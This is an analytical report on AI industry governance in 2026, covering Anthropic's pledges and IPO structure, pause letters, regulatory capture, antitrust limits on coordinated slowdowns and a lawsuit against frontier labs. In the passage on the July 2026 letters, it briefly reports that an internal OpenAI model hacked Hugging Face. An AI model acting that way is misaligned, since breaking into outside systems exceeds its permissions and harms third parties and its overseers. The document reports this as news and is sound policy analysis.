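The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, blames the race between developers in its newsletter *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is less forgiving. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says Anthropic was giving up a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She also thinks its policy always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the ordinary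 errors of today's chatbots.

The timing fits Khlaaf's account, but a company that has just raised $30 billion does not urgently need money. If Kaplan's explanation is right, Anthropic would accept a pause that also bound its rivals, but nobody has yet been able to test this. Whatever the motive, Anthropic could easily break the promise because it wrote the promise itself and could change it. Anthropic's public benefit status and its trust did not prevent the change.

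### The stock market listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It now has five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
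| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose them without anyone else's support. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the public's vote. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it.

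This protects Anthropic from impatient investors but gives the public much less protection from the founders. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, concludes from the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them, and that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The four trustees at the time were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

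The founders have also limited their own financial interest by pledging to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Anthropic put another 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund. Unlike a windfall clause, the fund does not require enormous profits first. But its wealth consists of Anthropic shares, so the causes it supports will have more money if the company grows quickly.

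Suppliers also bought shares in Anthropic. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, lists Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC as buyers in a $26 billion private sale. They received no general voting rights, but some have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that having these contractual rights does not mean any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

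Anthropic's spending commitments are a more obvious source of pressure. It owes $70.7 billion in the year from 30 September 2026 and about $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The roughly $117 billion it expects to keep from the share sales would cover the first amount but only 13 per cent of the second. Customers or new investors must provide the rest, regardless of who holds the voting power.

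Anthropic chose to take on this dependence in advance. Mowshowitz calculates that before the listing it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. But it had ordered computing capacity on the assumption that it would keep growing. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as an admission that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Competition led Anthropic to place the orders, which will make it harder for the company to slow down even if competition eases.

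### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety and a large group of public figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that it admits could escape human control, of weakening its safety pledges while using safety as a brand, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

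The signatories rarely agree about AI. They include Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster development under the name Beff Jezos. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an AI ethics company, and Oliver Hart, an economist who won a Nobel Prize for work on contracts that cannot anticipate every situation, also signed. One faction's interests are therefore unlikely to explain the statement, but the signatories would also disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

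In March the Center for AI Safety blamed competition for the weaker pledge. The November statement blames Anthropic's decisions, calling its conduct a "reckless attempt to amass power". The two positions are compatible, because a company can face strong pressure and still be responsible for how it responds. The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" does not fit the February change, which Kaplan publicly defended. The statement's text gives no example of self-serving lobbying.

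Anthropic had answered a similar accusation two months earlier, when a departing researcher said it was "gambling with our lives". In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its scaling policy, which still describes when to slow down. This reply does not settle the dispute, because a company's safeguards can be stronger than its rivals' and still be inadequate.

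### Comparing three legal forms

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University, compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic (Lévesque, 2026). The AI Now Institute published the report on the day of Anthropic's listing. All three companies claim to serve humanity, but DeepMind belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation, with none of the special structures found at OpenAI and Anthropic.

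Lévesque describes each structure and then examines what the company did. If the structures worked, OpenAI and Anthropic would have behaved differently from Google, and OpenAI would have behaved differently as its structure changed. She finds that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and choose money when it conflicts with their mission. She attributes this to the cost of building AI, which forces companies to keep raising funds. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

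*Coming Soon* (Lévesque 2026), a summary of the report, predicts that going public will weaken the incentive to put mission first but will give campaigners new tools. Listed companies must disclose more and can face legal action if they mislead investors. Activists can also buy shares. At Anthropic they could not outvote the founders, but they could sue over the balance between mission and profit if they held $2 million in shares. That threshold is far easier to reach than 2 per cent of the company, which would be $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

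Her comparison is good evidence that legal structures matter less than their designers hoped, but weaker evidence that dependence on capital is the reason. Google pays for DeepMind largely out of its own profits and needs outside investors less than either start-up does. If Google behaves as the start-ups do, competition or an ordinary desire for profit may explain more than the need to raise money. With only three companies, all competing with one another, the comparison cannot separate these causes. It can also miss harm that a structure prevented, such as OpenAI becoming entirely free of its nonprofit.

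### The dispute with the Pentagon

Lévesque concludes that the companies resolve *any* conflict in favour of money, so one clear exception would count against this conclusion. The best candidate is Anthropic's dispute with the American military. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

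Anthropic went to court rather than give up its conditions. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a similar designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A company needs some of that ability to enforce any limit on how customers use its products.

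The direct cost was small, since Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 0.6 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The designation threatened more than that, because it could discourage military contractors from using Claude, and Anthropic still did not back down. However, its refusal may have helped it attract customers and employees who disliked the Pentagon's demands.

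It is also unclear whether Anthropic's legal structure made the difference. Google had no such structure in 2018, when employees pressed it to leave a Pentagon project and it promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. The contrast suggests that determined founders or employees can hold a company to a limit under any legal form, though founders who control the votes may be able to do so for longer.

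In early 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms but gave up its promise to pause alone. If the objection to pausing alone is that less careful rivals would carry on, it also applies to refusing the Pentagon, which could buy from other companies. One reply is that a person can reasonably refuse to take part in mass surveillance even if somebody else will do it, whereas a pause is worthwhile only if it makes the world safer. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic had less to lose by refusing the Pentagon. It lost one customer and perhaps some contractors, but with a long pause it could have lost its place among the leading developers. Its mission was strong enough for it to accept the smaller loss, but no leading AI company has yet taken a long pause alone.

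## The open letters calling for a pause or slowdown

AI companies that will not pause alone might still slow down if their competitors did too, and people worried about AI have twice written open letters to bring this about. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways of slowing the whole field. Political-economy critics objected that the first letter drew attention away from harms AI companies were already causing, and that the second could let those companies help write their own rules.

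### A six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for specialised regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

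The signatories argued that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. They warned of distant dangers, such as machines that might one day replace humanity, but also of propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs. They wrote that decisions about whether to take such risks "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a complaint that many political-economy critics share. Daron Acemoglu, Stuart Russell, Olle Häggström and Gillian Hadfield signed the letter, which had 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

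Elon Musk's signature attracted suspicion. His foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk also incorporated his own AI company in the month the letter was published, as Axios later pointed out. AI companies did not pause development after the letter.

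Even willing companies would have found the pause hard to carry out. Margaret Mitchell, who used to lead Google's research on ethical AI, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The obvious measure was the computing power used in training, but OpenAI had not published that figure. A company could also have spent the six months collecting data and chips for a larger training run, then started it as soon as the pause ended.

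### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

Mitchell had a particular reason to object, because the letter's first footnote cited her work to support a claim about the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence". The footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which she wrote with Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major, and over which Gebru left Google. The paper criticises large language models for their energy use and biases. It also argues that they string together likely words without understanding them, and that people wrongly see intelligence in the result.

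The four authors answered on 31 March with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. They blamed the harms of AI on "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and named three kinds: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data, label synthetic media and take responsibility for what their products produce.

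The four authors agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They mainly objected that the signatories treated AI development as a race that needed to slow down. They called that race "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" and rejected the idea that "our only choice is how fast to run".

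The critics were right that the letter does not mention data workers or the people whose writing the models learned from, and that it blames no particular company for any particular harm. A six-month pause would have done nothing for the labellers in Nairobi. But the charge that the letter hid present harms is less convincing, since the signatories also asked for liability, audits and protection against propaganda. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and whose work the letter also cites, told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences. The two sets of demands were compatible, since a government could have required companies to disclose their training data and also stopped them from training larger models.

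### Two letters in July 2026

The institute went further in October 2025, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed. The next major letter came from inside the companies and asked for much less.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after news that an internal OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support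 an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing this work, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

This caution let people with very different views sign. One OpenAI employee who signed is "not in favor of stopping", while another thinks an indefinite ban on AI development might soon become urgent. Nate Soares, who had signed the 2023 letter, thought the new one was "softpedaling" the danger.

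OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. More than 1,300 people eventually signed. An early count by the researcher Andrew Trask, using LinkedIn's staff numbers, found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google's AI division. These figures understate the support among senior researchers, who signed in large numbers. Most employees did not sign, though many may not have seen the letter or preferred to stay out of a public campaign.

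Four days earlier, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, had published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They wanted institutions to use open-weight models more. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they presented open development as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, it published its own statement, in which Amodei warned that criminals could use AI models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, though Anthropic said it had never called for a ban on open-weight models.

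Several of these companies had a commercial interest in the position they took. Nvidia sells chips for running models, so it gains when more organisations run their own. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which free alternatives undercut. But commercial interest does not explain everything, because Meta signed the open-weights letter as a company while its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. A company can combine the two positions, for example by releasing weaker models freely and limiting only the most advanced ones.

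### Would the companies write the rules?

Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that the open-weights letter and *Pacing the Frontier* are a problem in combination. The first would spread AI through the economy and public life, while the second could make a few companies "indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules meant to restrain them". Scott expects a two-tier arrangement in which everyone uses AI but the same companies still own the most powerful systems.

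*Pacing the Frontier* never mentions who owns the models, who does the data work or who profits. That omission is little reason to criticize a short letter about one danger, but it is a stronger reason to criticize a government that treats the letter as a complete AI policy.

The signatories left open the details that would determine whether the companies controlled the rules. Suppose one company is a year ahead of its closest rival. A rule that freezes every company at its present level would preserve that lead for as long as the rule lasted. A rule that bars anyone from going beyond the leader's present level would let the rival catch up within about a year. Both would slow the most advanced work, but the leader would much prefer the first. Its engineers would probably be advising the officials who chose between them.

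*Regulatory capture* is the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. In the classic version, set out by the economist George Stigler in 1971, established companies support strict rules, such as expensive licences, because newcomers cannot afford to comply. Companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak.

### What 100 news articles can show

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms by which companies influence regulation, including lobbying, political donations, hiring former officials, misinterpreting the law and exaggerating what AI can do. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles and marked every mechanism they found, recording 249 instances in total.

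The articles came from two sources. The first 25 were a random selection from a collection that the researchers had built up while studying capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories about AI policy, published around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The two groups gave very different results:

| | Researchers' own collection | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
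| Articles | 25 | 75 |
| Mechanisms found | 79 | 170 |
| Average per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles mentioning lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles mentioning officials who changed sides | 24% | 5% |

The Reuters articles are the better guide to ordinary news coverage, and 64 of the 75 contained at least one mechanism. But a mechanism is not the same as capture, since the list includes breaking copyright law and complaining about unfair rules, neither of which necessarily changes what a regulator does. The readers also found the categories hard to apply. Before discussing their answers, they marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35.

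Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether it affected any regulation. Their sample shows which tactics journalists report and how companies justify them. Because it comes from news coverage, it provides little evidence about influence that reporters never hear of, such as private meetings.

The study offers only limited support for Scott's argument. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 per cent of articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 per cent. None of the 11 recurring justifications was a warning about catastrophe. Companies mostly argued for fewer rules in this period, but the articles stop in March 2025 and companies may have changed their approach since.

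### Interviews and safety language

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a stricter definition of capture, which requires that industry influence lead to a policy that harms the public interest. In early 2024 they conducted 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most did not think American AI policy was captured yet. The majority worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that kept out competitors.

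In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned *agenda-setting*, or influencing which problems policymakers consider. This is the version of Scott's charge that best fits *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories encouraged the government to think about automated research rather than wages or ownership, though they did not ask for a favour. Wei and colleagues also point out that regulators need some of the industry's technical knowledge. They recommend building expertise in government and civil society so that officials can check what companies tell them.

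Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, explain how safety work can weaken regulation. Both are affiliated with the Berkeley research centre that Stuart Russell founded, so this criticism comes partly from within the safety field. One of their examples is testing models for dangerous capabilities. In 2024 Amodei argued that the "nascency" of this science was a reason not to make California's safety bill SB 1047 too prescriptive too early. A year earlier, OpenAI had told the US government that it should help such tests mature. If companies run the tests and also say the tests are too immature to put into law, lawmakers are likely to settle for voluntary promises.

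Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere. Amodei may also be right, since a law that locked in a bad test could do harm. One way to judge such an argument is to see whether the company supports laws that do not depend on the disputed science. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

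*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on possible American AI regulations and related government inquiries. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while those from universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is some evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. But the study covered only written comments, and companies with access to a minister have less need to submit them.

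### The safety side's reply

Defenders of safety regulation answer that companies have mostly fought it. Much of the industry opposed SB 1047, which the largest companies should have welcomed if they wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues also described industry efforts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing-power threshold for its stricter rules.

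Companies and investors have also spent money to oppose the people who write such laws. Birhane and colleagues mention a new political fund, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. In November 2025 the fund named Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, as its first target.

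The design of the bills also fits poorly with Stigler's theory, because a company that wanted to burden small rivals would have asked for rules that applied to them. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the strictest parts of SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Opponents of regulation also cite the risk of capture to argue against it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that regulating AI in haste may expose the public to capture by the companies lawmakers want to restrain. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the same danger to argue against a central AI regulator, yet finds that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. Its author, Dean Ball, has since joined OpenAI and signed *Pacing the Frontier*.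 Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that complain of capture when they would benefit from having no regulation.

The evidence therefore gives more reason to fear weak rules than overly strict ones. A narrower version of Scott's argument still holds. The companies could get a vague pacing scheme that they run themselves and that lets them claim to have dealt with the danger.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

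Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, said that a coordinated slowdown would bring "a host of eg antitrust issues". The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices or limit output, without considering any benefits. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

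An agreement not to train larger models would limit what the companies can offer. Customers would wait longer for better products, and the companies would save the cost of developing them. Customers would also pay more than they otherwise would if the slowdown stopped the rapid fall in AI prices. The companies could avoid some of this harm to customers by limiting only their most advanced training and continuing to compete on the price of existing models.

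Good intentions are a poor defence under antitrust law. In the 1970s an American society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would be making a very similar argument if they justified a slowdown by saying that racing makes them careless.

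European law is more flexible. It can permit a restrictive agreement that brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in the market. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine manufacturers to agree to stop selling their least energy-efficient models. Some cheap machines disappeared, but buyers saved on electricity and the manufacturers still competed on price. AI companies could find it harder to show that consumers benefit, because a prevented catastrophe is harder to measure than savings on electricity.

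Another European case shows why regulators are suspicious of cooperation between competitors. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust fumes better than the law required. The carmakers had discussed this at technical meetings, some of which served legitimate purposes. AI companies that met to set a common safety standard could likewise agree on a low one, and the public would lose the stronger safety measures that one of them might have adopted on its own.

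### More rivals or fewer?

In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examine 14 ways AI developers might cooperate, from auditing one another's systems to helping a rival that is close to a breakthrough. They think cooperation would make AI safer, so they identify where each form could conflict with competition law, mainly in the EU, and suggest ways to reduce the conflict.

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman start from the opposite concern in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that too few companies control the most important layers of the AI industry, which range from chips and cloud services to models and applications. Their remedies include separating businesses that operate in several layers, requiring companies to serve all customers on equal terms, and providing public alternatives. An AI Now Institute article in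 Tech Policy Press also calls for strong antitrust enforcement against concentrated power in the AI market.

More rivals would make a voluntary slowdown harder to sustain. Suppose that each company has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a promise to slow down, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is about 77 per cent with five companies and 36 per cent with twenty. An antimonopoly policy that created many developers could therefore make the agreements that safety researchers want much less reliable.

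This conflict largely disappears if a government sets the limit. Narechania and Sitaraman draw on the law of railways, telephone networks and electricity companies, which public officials supervised closely. A regulator with similar authority could set the pace for every developer, whether there were five or twenty, so the companies would not need to trust one another. Antimonopoly scholars and safety researchers could both support such a regulator, though it would need to resist pressure from the companies it supervised.

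### Which forms of cooperation are lawful

Companies can cooperate a good deal without breaking American law, but the legal risk grows as they come closer to jointly deciding what to build or when to sell it.

| Form of cooperation | Likely position in the United States |
|---|---|
| One company slows down by its own decision | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Companies jointly ask the government for a slowdown | Generally lawful, even if the result would reduce competition |
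| Companies share safety research or warn one another about security flaws | Usually lawful if they do not discuss prices or release plans |
| Companies write voluntary safety standards | Usually lawful if the process is fair and does not exclude rivals |
| Companies agree on limits to training or release dates | Serious risk of illegality |
| Congress requires a slowdown | Antitrust law would not stand in the way |

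The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* faced little antitrust risk because they addressed the government. Five state lawmakers took a riskier approach in September 2026. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on AI laboratories to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the companies would negotiate together and outsiders could verify. The statement does not mention antitrust law or protect the companies if a customer sues. A state can shield private companies from federal antitrust law only if it clearly adopts the policy and its officials actively supervise what the companies do.

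*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause related work and notify other developers, who would pause too. All of them would resume after putting suitable precautions in place. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that a laboratory should pause if it finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Developers could coordinate these pauses voluntarily, by contract, through a shared auditor or because a law required it. The legal form is important because Alaga and Schuett identify competition law as a major obstacle, and a contract between developers would raise that problem most directly.

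Congress has made exceptions to antitrust law before. A 1984 law ensures that courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and reduces the potential damages for companies that register their project. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements approved and supervised by the government. In 2020 the government used it to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. A similar agreement for AI could allow a joint slowdown under government supervision. It would still need an end date and rules against discussing prices, or the companies could use it to protect themselves from competition after the danger had passed.

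### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which would require neither an agreement between the companies nor a new law. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

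The case combines the two traditions. The plaintiffs use consumer law, a favourite tool of people who want to limit corporate power, to prevent the kind of disaster that safety researchers fear. The case also puts statements that critics often dismiss as marketing to a new use. *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed, refers to "a real risk" that AI will develop beyond human control. The companies could tell the court they were exaggerating, but that would embarrass them before regulators and investors. If they stand by the warnings, they have to explain why it is fair to keep building AI.

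California's main law on the subject, the Unfair Competition Law, lets courts order a company to stop an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property because of the practice. The state's supreme court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it ruled that staff time spent countering a practice could count as a loss. It is harder to persuade a judge that developing a product can be unfair because of a disaster that has not happened. Executives' warnings are evidence that they take the danger seriously, but not of how likely it is. California courts have also refused to use this law to settle complex questions of economic policy, which they prefer to leave to lawmakers and regulators.

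A court order would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a judge have not agreed among themselves to restrict output. It would also bind all five companies, so none would fall behind the others by complying. But it would not bind developers outside the case, and the best Chinese developers are close enough that they could soon overtake the companies that had stopped.

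## Why the two analyses led to opposite priorities

Political-economy critics and safety researchers often agree about what an AI company did but ask governments for different things. Granting one group's request would sometimes set back the other's. In other cases, a government could grant both, and the groups differ only over which is more urgent.

| Question | Most critics | Most safety researchers | Conflict or emphasis? |
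|---|---|---|---|
| How many AI developers should there be? | More, so that no company has too much power | Fewer, or any number under a common limit | Conflict if companies must agree among themselves; emphasis if a government sets the limit |
| What should happen to compute? | Reduce the power of the few companies that own it | Use the few suppliers to monitor developers | Mostly emphasis |
| Which company staff are allies? | Data workers, and employees who organise against management | Senior researchers and executives who worry about the technology | Emphasis |
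| Should companies release open-weight models? | Usually yes, though this will not end dependence on large companies | Not the most dangerous ones, because nobody can recall them | Conflict over the most capable models |
| What should governments regulate first? | Working conditions, data and monopoly | The training and testing of the most advanced models | Emphasis, though lawmakers have limited time |

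The conflict over open models is the hardest to avoid, because a company that publishes a model for universities also makes it available to criminals. The other conflicts in the table leave more room for compromise than the hostility between the groups suggests. The groups' priorities may differ because of what they expect from AI, how they explain events, whom they most want to protect, who pays them or where they trained.

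### What AI will be able to do

People who expect AI to surpass humans at most mental work within a few years have an obvious reason to ask whether anyone will be able to control it, while those who expect an unreliable product are more likely to ask who profits from overselling it. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call this difference in expectations arguably one of the root differences between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. In their account, safety researchers generally think that people will eventually build agents they cannot control, but ethics researchers consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future.

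In 2025 the AI Now Institute described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a "mythology". It cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. It also cited scholars who argue that large models can only compress and remix what people have made. It dismissed FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, as measuring only a narrow ability to answer closed-ended questions.

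AI then advanced much faster than this account allowed. According to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), models scored 94 per cent on FrontierMath by September 2026. They also solved open problems. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

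A defender of the "remix" argument could reply that these proofs recombine known methods, as most proofs by human mathematicians do. But if remixing can overturn a conjecture that had stood for 80 years, we can no longer infer what AI cannot do from calling its work remixing. The survey has held up better, since its respondents doubted that scaling alone would be enough, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms, rather than more computing power, had dominated recent progress. The respondents may have been right about scaling, but that does not necessarily mean progress will be slow.

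AI Now was also right that companies use the term AGI very loosely. It reports that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits, which measures sales as much as intelligence. Informed people disagree about how soon AI could do all human work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, while Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

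Several of the critics' claims depended on AI being weak, including that models cannot produce anything new, that talk of AGI hides how shallow they are, and that warnings about extinction merely make flawed products look powerful. Events in 2026 refuted the first claim and seriously weakened the other two, but they did not show that AI will escape control. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, the evaluation group METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. But METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards, so its finding will become less reassuring as models improve.

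Most of the critique does not depend on AI being weak. A later model's ability to prove theorems would not change the $1.32 an hour that a labeller in Nairobi earned, or give Māori speakers more say over their recordings. Companies can use talk of AGI to attract investors and delay regulation even if they turn out to be right about it. AI Now's objection that such talk sidelines people with practical knowledge, such as nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI, also applies to very capable systems. Its doubts about profit still apply too. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026), from The Next Web, put the company's adjusted operating loss for that quarter at $10.9 billion. The argument about concentration is stronger if AI is very capable, because an owner of AI that can do most jobs has more power than an owner of an unreliable chatbot.

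Beliefs about AI explain much of the disagreement over urgency, but less of the disagreement over whom to blame. According to Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, for example, the philosopher Émile Torres supports a moratorium on AI research and considers a technological catastrophe at the present pace "a matter of when rather than if", yet is among the safety field's harshest opponents. Critics also kept the same targets as AI improved, and Scott and Lévesque were still writing about corporate power in 2026.

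### Structures, decisions and what each side takes for granted

Critics often say that they study structures while safety researchers study individual mistakes. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a version of this difference. When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for a historical inequality that the system has reproduced. If a hiring program rejects women, for example, a safety researcher might suspect that it was given the wrong target, and an ethics researcher might suspect that it learned from a company that rarely promoted women.

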